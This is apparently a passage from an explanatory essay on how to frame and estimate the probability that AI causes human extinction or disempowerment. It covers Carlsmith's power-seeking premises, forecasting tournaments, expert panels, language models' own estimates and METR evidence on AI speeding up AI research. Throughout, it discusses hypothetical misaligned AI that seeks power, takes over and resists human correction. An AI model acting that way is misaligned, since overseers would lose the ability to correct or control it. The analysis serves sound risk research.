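Aaron Snoswell and Niusha Shafiabady gave opposite answers, but about different technology, so each could accept most of what the other wrote. Snoswell said no about AI "the way technology currently stands", and added that future technology could change his assessment. Shafiabady said yes because leading models are rapidly gaining general abilities, which make large-scale misuse more likely and could erode human control.

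People can test existing systems, but a reassuring result may be out of date within a year. Most of the fear is about superintelligence, which nobody can test yet. A good compromise is to define the system by what it can do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose estimates appear in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, asks about AI "powerful enough to make human labor obsolete". A definition like this will probably stay useful longer than one that names a technology, such as large language models, because developers may switch to another.

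However, the danger doesn't depend only on ability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may be brilliant at mathematics or software engineering but have little influence outside the setting where people use it. The same model is more dangerous if it can control a factory or act for weeks without approval. A careful question therefore also includes what the system can reach and how closely people supervise it.

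### The conditions assumed

An answer that assumes no new regulation, much as Kestin and Soares asked their audience to do, measures how dangerous the present course is, which helps someone decide whether to regulate. An unconditional answer is more useful to a person planning their own life, but it requires forecasting politics. If nobody states the condition, readers will tend to mistake a warning for a prediction.

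This matters more for AI than for asteroids, because predictions about AI can change how it develops. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause by expecting superhuman AI, before it exists. Governments might respond to frightening forecasts by restricting AI so tightly that the forecasts never come true. That would not make a researcher wrong to have said "20% if we carry on like this", but nobody could check her estimate.

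Some conditions settle most of the question in advance. People answering a question that begins "If AI takes over" must take human disempowerment as given, so they estimate only how many people would die.

### The period

A short period, such as ten years, is more relevant to the decisions people have to make now, and they will find out sooner whether the event happened. A longer one includes technology that takes decades to build. "Ever" includes everything, but a figure for "ever", or one with no stated period, is almost useless for comparison because the probability can only rise as the period gets longer.

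The period a question covers can also start at an event. Christiano asks about the ten years after somebody builds powerful AI, so people who disagree about when that will happen can still compare their views on what would follow.

The question must also specify what has to happen before the deadline. If AI took control in 2095 and the last human died in 2150, that would count as "disempowerment by 2100" but not as "extinction by 2100". Greenblatt deals with this by counting any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. For the gradual route, the natural date is the last moment when people could still have reversed the process, though they might recognise that moment only much later, if at all.

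### The kind of answer

Vermeer's team investigated whether extinction is possible and concluded that it is. This rules out the view that the idea is absurd, but it doesn't give a probability. For someone who wants to know how likely extinction is, a number is better than a word like "unlikely", which can mean 5% to one person and something different to another.

Many people really want to know whether the risk is likely enough to act on, and that doesn't depend on the probability alone. Ben Garfinkel puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at only 0.4%, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, and still thinks major efforts to understand and reduce it are justified. Richards and colleagues also think extinction is possible but very unlikely, yet they don't want preventing it to be a global priority. They compare the argument for prioritizing it to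 Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable the loss.

That comparison is fair when someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, but the case for action doesn't depend on that assumption. A 0.4% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 32 million expected deaths. Richards and colleagues can still argue that attention and money are limited, and that some other use of them might do more good. Someone who answers only "yes, it's possible" hasn't settled any of this, but the listener may well take the answer to mean that we should act.

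### A worked example

The vague question might become "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment by the end of 2100, by any route, if somebody builds superintelligence before then?" Suppose a forecaster answers 10%. She also thinks that there is a 50% chance somebody builds it by then, that there is no risk without it, and that a fifth of these catastrophes would be extinctions.

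| Question about the period to 2100 | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, given superintelligence | Starting estimate | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 10% × 50% | 5% |
| Extinction | 5% × one fifth | 1% |

She could truthfully tell three journalists 10%, 5% and 1%, and they could report that three experts disagree tenfold.

The 5% also assumes no risk without superintelligence, an assumption Kasirzadeh would reject. If the risk without superintelligence were 2%, the half of possible futures in which nobody builds it would add one percentage point, raising the 5% to 6%. Regulation changes the figures too. Suppose the forecaster's 10% also assumed no new rules, but she thinks there is an even chance of rules that would halve the danger without affecting whether anyone builds superintelligence. Her 10% would then fall to 7.5% and her original 5% to 3.75%.

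Estimates for different periods also need converting to a common one. A 10% risk over ten years leaves a 90% chance of surviving all ten. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same result, but this shortcut fails over longer periods. At that rate, the risk over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 would be about 54%, not the 74% you get by adding up the yearly risks, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before it.

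The forecaster's 5% by 2100 is roughly 0.07% a year. A risk of 10% over ten years is twice as large in total, but about fifteen times as large per year. Yearly rates are useful for comparing estimates, but they make poor forecasts for AI because the danger depends on which systems exist. Hubinger, for example, was worried about future models, so he presumably expects most of the danger towards the end of his ten years.

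### Four published figures

Published estimates seldom specify all six parts. Snoswell and colleagues report that Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave about 5% in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, although his final estimate was above 10%. Christiano's figure is 20%, and Greenblatt gives 25% for extinction after a takeover.

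| | Hinton, 10–20% | Carlsmith (draft), about 5% | Christiano, 20% | Greenblatt, about 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction | Existential catastrophe, with the share for extinction unstated | Most humans die | Extinction, with listed exceptions |
| Cause | Unstated | Misaligned, power-seeking AI | Unstated | Takeover by misaligned AI |
| Kind of system | Unstated | Highly capable AI that can plan and act | AI that makes human labour obsolete | Unstated, except that it can take over |
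| Conditions | Unstated | None, so the figure includes the chance that nobody builds such AI | Unstated whether somebody certainly builds such AI | AI has already taken over |
| Period | Three decades | By 2070 | Ten years after powerful AI | 300 years after takeover, whose date is unstated |
| Kind of answer | Probability, with no view on action | Probability, with no view on action | Probability, with no view on action | Probability that should rarely affect action |

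Greenblatt's number is the highest of the four, but that doesn't make him the most pessimistic, because his estimate assumes a takeover that may never happen. Christiano puts the probability of AI takeover at 22%. Multiplying this by Greenblatt's 25% gives a 5.5% chance of extinction through takeover, but that figure is unreliable because the two may not mean the same thing by "takeover". Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against combining estimates that rest on different conditions or periods.

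The gaps also call for different follow-up questions. Hinton's listeners should ask him about the cause, because they can't tell whether he is more afraid of terrorists or of machines that nobody can control. Readers could ask Carlsmith how much of his 5% is extinction. The most important question for Christiano is whether his 20% assumes that somebody will build powerful AI. If it does, and there is only an even chance that anyone will, his overall figure is 10%.

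## Putting a probability on the rewritten question

Even when a question specifies the outcome, the period and the conditions, someone still has to estimate the probability. There are no past cases of AI ending humanity to base an estimate on, so forecasters either break the event into smaller steps that are easier to judge or ask many people and take the median. Both approaches have given answers that differ about tenfold on the same question, and in one survey a different answer format changed the result by a factor of almost a million.

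### Breaking the outcome into stages

Joseph Carlsmith's 5% comes from the best-known calculation of this kind, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power their makers never meant them to have will cause an existential catastrophe. The systems he had in mind would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

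Carlsmith split the catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Others have since given their own probabilities, including the forecaster Eli Lifland in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and Nate Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
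|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 80% | 95% |
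| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 30% | 69% |

The bottom row is the product of the others. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people can build the systems and an 80% chance that they then have strong reasons to, so the chance of both is 52%. Multiplying by the third premise's 40% gives about 21%, and multiplying by the last three gives 5.1%.

This method is useful because it shows where people disagree. Lifland's overall probability is about six times Carlsmith's, although they give the same probability that anyone will be able to build the systems. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth premises, where Lifland's numbers are about twice as high.

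On the third, Carlsmith expected tests to reveal many problems in advance, and companies to have reasons not to release a system they could not trust. Lifland objects that this framing makes readers think about one system or one company, when safety requires that nobody releases a dangerous system. With many companies and countries involved, a very high probability of failure may be reasonable even if it sounds overconfident.

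On the fifth, Carlsmith thought the world might respond in time, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas and far from losing everything. Soares doubts such a warning would come, because he thinks few systems would be able to do that much damage but unable to cause a total loss. He also expects a poor response if a warning comes, since COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

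By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his early estimate of 5% to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from late 2025, he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species. That figure has no deadline and covers more than power-seeking, so it doesn't show exactly how far his view has moved.

The first two premises are the most out of date. In 2021 it was reasonable to leave a 35% chance that nobody could build such systems by 2070 and a 20% chance that nobody would have much reason to. Companies now compete to sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, so the second doubt is settled and the first is hard to defend with 44 years still to go. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 9.9%, almost double the original estimate. The 40% for the third premise may also be out of date, because Carlsmith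 chose it partly because he expected fifty years to allow a lot of progress. The fourth and fifth premises are still open, since no AI system has done damage on anything like that scale.

Even in 2021 he did not want anyone to rely on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

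### Whether multiplication biases the answer

Soares thinks the method produced much of Carlsmith's low estimate. A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability near 50%. Whatever the subject, multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. Once Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

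Yudkowsky's main diagnosis is that people don't change their minds enough when they only imagine the earlier stages. Anyone who had actually watched Trump get through the first four stages would have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought and would probably get through the fifth. Similarly, if AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, then the safety tests, the companies and probably the regulators have failed, so the chance that things get worse after that should be higher than it seems now.

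Carlsmith replies that some outcomes really do need many separate things to happen, and that multiplying the probabilities is correct in those cases. His example is getting hit by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He also ran a version of his argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. If the number of stages determined the result, the shorter version should have given a much higher probability. But he already had the longer version in mind and was trying to keep his numbers consistent, which weakens this evidence.

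Multiplying probabilities can also make doom look likely. In an example with invented numbers, Soares supposes that humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%) and researchers work on it seriously and competently (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without all three, much as others object that his own premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. Adding probabilities can bias the result too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that anyone who lists enough routes to a disaster, and slightly overestimates each, will get a very large total.

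A forecaster can check her estimate by calculating the probability of survival as well as the probability of catastrophe. The two should add up to 100%. If she gets 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival, the total is only 27.5%, and she should go back through the stages to find the error.

Some people who think the total is too high object to using a single number for each stage. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that this hides how uncertain the number is. Allowing for that uncertainty, he puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that nobody controls at about 1.6%, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. The second claim could hold even if the overall probability were much higher. Suppose there are nine chances in ten that the true risk is 1% and one in ten that it is 50%. The risk is then probably 1%, but anyone placing a bet should use the average, 5.9%.

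### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The other way to get a number is to ask many people, preferably people who have thought hard about the subject or have a good forecasting record. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers, and others were superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years.

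The experts and superforecasters worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and earned money for persuading each other. The organisers could not reward a correct prediction of extinction after the event, so they also paid participants for predicting what others would say. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

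AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction caused by AI, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, but in relative terms they were almost as far apart on nuclear war. Nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the ratio was about eight. AI experts may therefore not be unusually alarmed about the danger they study, and the self-selection that probably raises estimates among AI safety specialists may affect experts on other dangers too.

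Months of argument changed few minds. In the discussion below the announcement, several participants blame the format. One spent ninety minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Most of the dozen people on their team were anonymous. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A later project with fewer people and longer discussions didn't get the two sides to agree either.

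### What the 2025 accuracy check showed

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
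| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on every row, but that may be because they expect fast progress in whatever they study, so it isn't a clear reason to trust their 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%. On climate technology, where progress was slow, experts were further off. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

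The most accurate quarter of participants were also not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the rest, so nobody can use these scores to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

That isn't surprising, because the scored questions were about how fast AI would improve, and a forecast of extinction depends at least as much on what happens afterwards. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.4% by combining a 50% chance of superintelligence this century with a 0.8% chance that it would kill everyone. If she becomes certain that superintelligence is coming, her forecast rises to 0.8%, still far below the experts' median of 3%. To reach 3%, she would also have to raise her estimate of the danger. She might have some reason to, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but she couldn't work out how much to raise it from an olympiad result.

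The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he has, that would count against the superforecasters again, but it wouldn't settle how dangerous the technology is.

### A continuing panel

A tournament gives one set of answers, which goes out of date. Since June 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of a group that began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a round from May and June 2026, in which panelists estimated, among other things, the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within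 five years.

Experts answered for two different worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Their medians were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe that killed a billion people would meet the threshold even though humanity could recover from it, so the 10% is not an estimate of extinction. The question also excludes disempowerment that kills few people. Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at any single cell, since the same experts think rapid progress makes the danger about five times as large by 2100. The slow-progress scenario already looks unlikely, given what AI agents can do in 2026.

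Calculating an overall forecast from this table requires a probability of rapid progress. The panel's best-known figure, 23%, is the average expert's prediction of what *percentage of the panel* would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. Multiplying it by the 10% would not give a meaningful forecast, because a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election. The closest of three scenarios also need not be a good match. The institute's first report, in 2025, said that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, and the institute corrected this wording after readers pointed out the mistake.

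The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. So superforecasters, whose 2022 estimates of extinction were very low, expect AI to cause serious harm but doubt that it will cause extinction.

The public's median estimate of a 35% chance that AI will kill 50 people in the next 25 years is surprisingly low compared with opinion polls. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. The samples differ, but people also seem to answer differently when asked for a number than when offered the word "likely".

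### How the answer format changes the number

The way a survey asks for a probability can greatly change the answers. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked educated members of the public for the probability of extinction. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower, a difference that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

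A percentage probably makes people think of numbers from 1 to 99, which they know from elections and weather forecasts, while "1 in X" makes them think of lotteries. Someone who only wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" might write 1% in one format and one in a million in the other without noticing that the second is ten thousand times smaller.

The survey changed the answer format and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested testing this by having one group answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning, and another answer "1 in X" after seeing common ones, such as a coin landing tails.

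The size of the effect surprised the organisers. One staff member, giving a personal view, expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly held a view already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems right, but an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still be very large. If the other format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of a thousand and the experts' 3% by a factor of ten thousand, both groups would put the chance of extinction at roughly 1 in 300,000, and their well-known disagreement would disappear.

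Before settling on 0.5%, forecasters can at least ask whether "1 in 200" still sounds right, and whether extinction really is that much more likely than some rare event whose frequency is known.

### The argument that the numbers are worthless

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, think no refinement of these methods will help. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

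One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer knows how often drivers of a certain age crash, and those drivers are its reference class. Extinction from AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using the industrial revolution and animal extinctions, but we can't learn much from either about whether people can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

Another is to calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, so they can extrapolate to an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. (Carlsmith's multiplication is no substitute, since every number that goes into it is his own judgement.)

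The remaining option is to trust the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to something so different, and that nobody could tell from a realistic record whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

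They suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it, and some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so a cautious forecaster will err upwards. The only available check suggests that forecasts are too low, since superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the olympiad gold it went on to win. But a person can easily underestimate AI's chance of winning a medal and still overestimate its chance of killing everyone.

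Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call a risk "negligible" and say that restricting AI would increase the danger. She would like to know by how much, since a number would at least let people find out whether they disagree.

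She also thinks changes in a forecast are useful even if its level is doubtful. In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, newspapers disagreed about whether it would. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. However, those forecasters could draw on earlier wars and learned the outcome within weeks. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts with what happened.

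Hickman's best example contains a mistake. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise that estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already amounts to one in a hundred thousand, ten times the starting estimate. The mistake helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if she had written "very unlikely" each time.

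Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, and that a government citing such a figure should be asked for its reasons. They are less convincing when they suggest that the figures tend to be too high. If we can't tell whether a forecast is accurate, we can't tell whether it's inflated either, and their argument supports 0.01% no better than it supports 10%. A breakdown like Carlsmith's also partly meets their demand for reasons, because a sceptic can say which of his probabilities she thinks is too high, and by how much.

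### Asking the AI systems

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the Expert Survey's general question about extinction or disempowerment (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, giving a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

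The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and nine in ten models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The equivalent range for the human researchers who answered the same question was 0% to 70%. The models' answers about the cause were also similar, with 88% naming loss of control over AI and almost none naming malicious use. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates.

The language models' agreement on 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 human experts working separately would be. The models learn from much the same text, which includes the published surveys and the arguments about them, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers then train the models further to answer in ways people find acceptable, and a moderate number is unlikely to draw objections. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely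 to be independent judgements and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

Averaging many forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel out, but errors that all the forecasters share do not. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. For 241 models with a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The true correlation is unknown and could well be higher. The same formula applies to people who read the same books and go to the same meetups, though human answers vary enough to show that they don't all have a single source.

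More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. The higher figures may reflect better information about what such systems can do, or more exposure to what worried people write. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data and asking again. If the answer were still 10%, it would not be a repeated survey result, but it would still be based on what the same people who disagree about AI have written.

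## Judging what counts as evidence

Estimating the risk from AI requires deciding which observations should raise or lower the estimate. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that people who fear extinction have no such observations in mind. He asked, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and complained that they mostly answer that nobody can prove extinction won't happen.

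### Whether the claim can be tested

Andreessen was applying a standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that it must be possible for an observation to show that a scientific theory is wrong. "AI will eventually kill everyone" fails this standard, because every further year of survival is compatible with it. A deadline helps a little, since people alive in 2101 could refute the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2100.

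Researchers can test the reasons for expecting extinction without observing extinction itself. The usual argument for loss of control rests on three premises: AI systems will become able to overpower people, they will pursue goals nobody meant them to have, and people will be unable to correct them. Each premise implies something about what AI systems will do in the next few years. If they stop improving, or reliably accept correction as they become more capable, the argument gets weaker.

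Andreessen's essay also makes a testable claim, that AI "doesn't have goals" because it isn't alive. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, calls this line a strong candidate for the most questionable assumptions in one short sentence. If a goal is a felt desire, no test can settle whether AI has one. But the argument about loss of control only requires systems that keep steering towards an outcome despite obstacles, and AI agents already do that on individual tasks. It is harder to determine whether they have goals that last from one task to the next, but people can investigate that too.

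Some people have a bad habit of taking a model's misbehaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. If either result would raise their estimate of the danger, they should have raised it before running the test.

### How far evidence should move an estimate

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind about the claim, however alarming it looks.

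Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12% and a worried forecaster puts it at 20%, the medians of two groups of forecasters who debated the subject at length. They agree that a certain finding has a 60% chance of turning up if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 3. Then the finding turns up. The table uses 10,000 possible futures to show what each should now believe.

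| | Sceptic | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with a catastrophe | 12 | 2,000 |
| Those in which the finding turns up (60%) | 7.2 | 1,200 |
| Futures without a catastrophe | 9,988 | 8,000 |
| Those in which the finding turns up (20%) | 1,997.6 | 1,600 |
| Catastrophes as a share of all futures with the finding | 0.36% | 43% |

Odds give the same answer more quickly. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The worried forecaster's 20% is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.75, and converting back to a probability (0.75 divided by 1.75) gives 43%.

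Both people reasoned correctly from the same finding, but the gap between their estimates grew from about 20 percentage points to about 42. The worried forecaster's odds are still roughly 200 times the sceptic's, because both multiplied their odds by 3. To reach 10% (odds of one to nine), the sceptic would need evidence with a ratio of about 90. Four separate findings with a ratio of 3 would take her to about 9% and the worried forecaster to 95%.

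So two sides can still disagree after a dramatic piece of news without either one ignoring it. Most real disputes are messier than this example because people also disagree about the ratio. Ratios can also be multiplied together only if the findings are independent, and ten reports of the same flaw in the same model are closer to one finding than to ten.

### Capability trends and AI-assisted research

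METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled human would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate of doubling, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so if the trend held, the 27-hour figure would rise to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in late 2027.

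Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm, as it does for a new research direction.

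The trend is strong evidence against the view that AI will never manage long, difficult projects, but much weaker evidence about whether people will keep control of AI. Futures in which AI destroys humanity and futures in which it makes everyone rich would both probably begin with rapidly improving AI, so for someone who already expected rapid improvement, the likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1.

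Another METR finding bears on how fast the danger could arrive. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

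The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". Readers therefore have to treat the conclusion as testimony, and ask how likely METR would be to reach it if it were false. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and its staff had not expected much acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a poor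 explanation. But METR also depends on companies for future access, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. (A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.)

People who read the same report drew very different lessons from it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Capability grows through more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple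 model that weights the two equally, tripling the rate of discovery with no extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for uncertainty at each step and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly ten times as much.

The calculation is useful, but its result depends heavily on the assumed overall speed-up. If the true speed-up is METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same steps give algorithms improving 1.8 times as fast and labour only about three times as productive. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which fits her ten, but this agreement is weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey offered little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

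Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is as worried as Cotra, but he wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the report had led him to make only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. This fits the arithmetic above, since evidence can't move someone much if he was already nearly sure of what it shows. People's shock at a report is therefore a poor guide to how worried they are, because someone who finds it shocking may have started out much less worried than someone who doesn't, and may still be.

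Anthropic's risk reporting shows how much can depend on a threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This mattered because its safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. Such a figure can be described as "less than 2" or "about 2", although the two descriptions sound like different findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic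 announced that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported the opposite, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It said that people remained involved even though AI was automating some of the work. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

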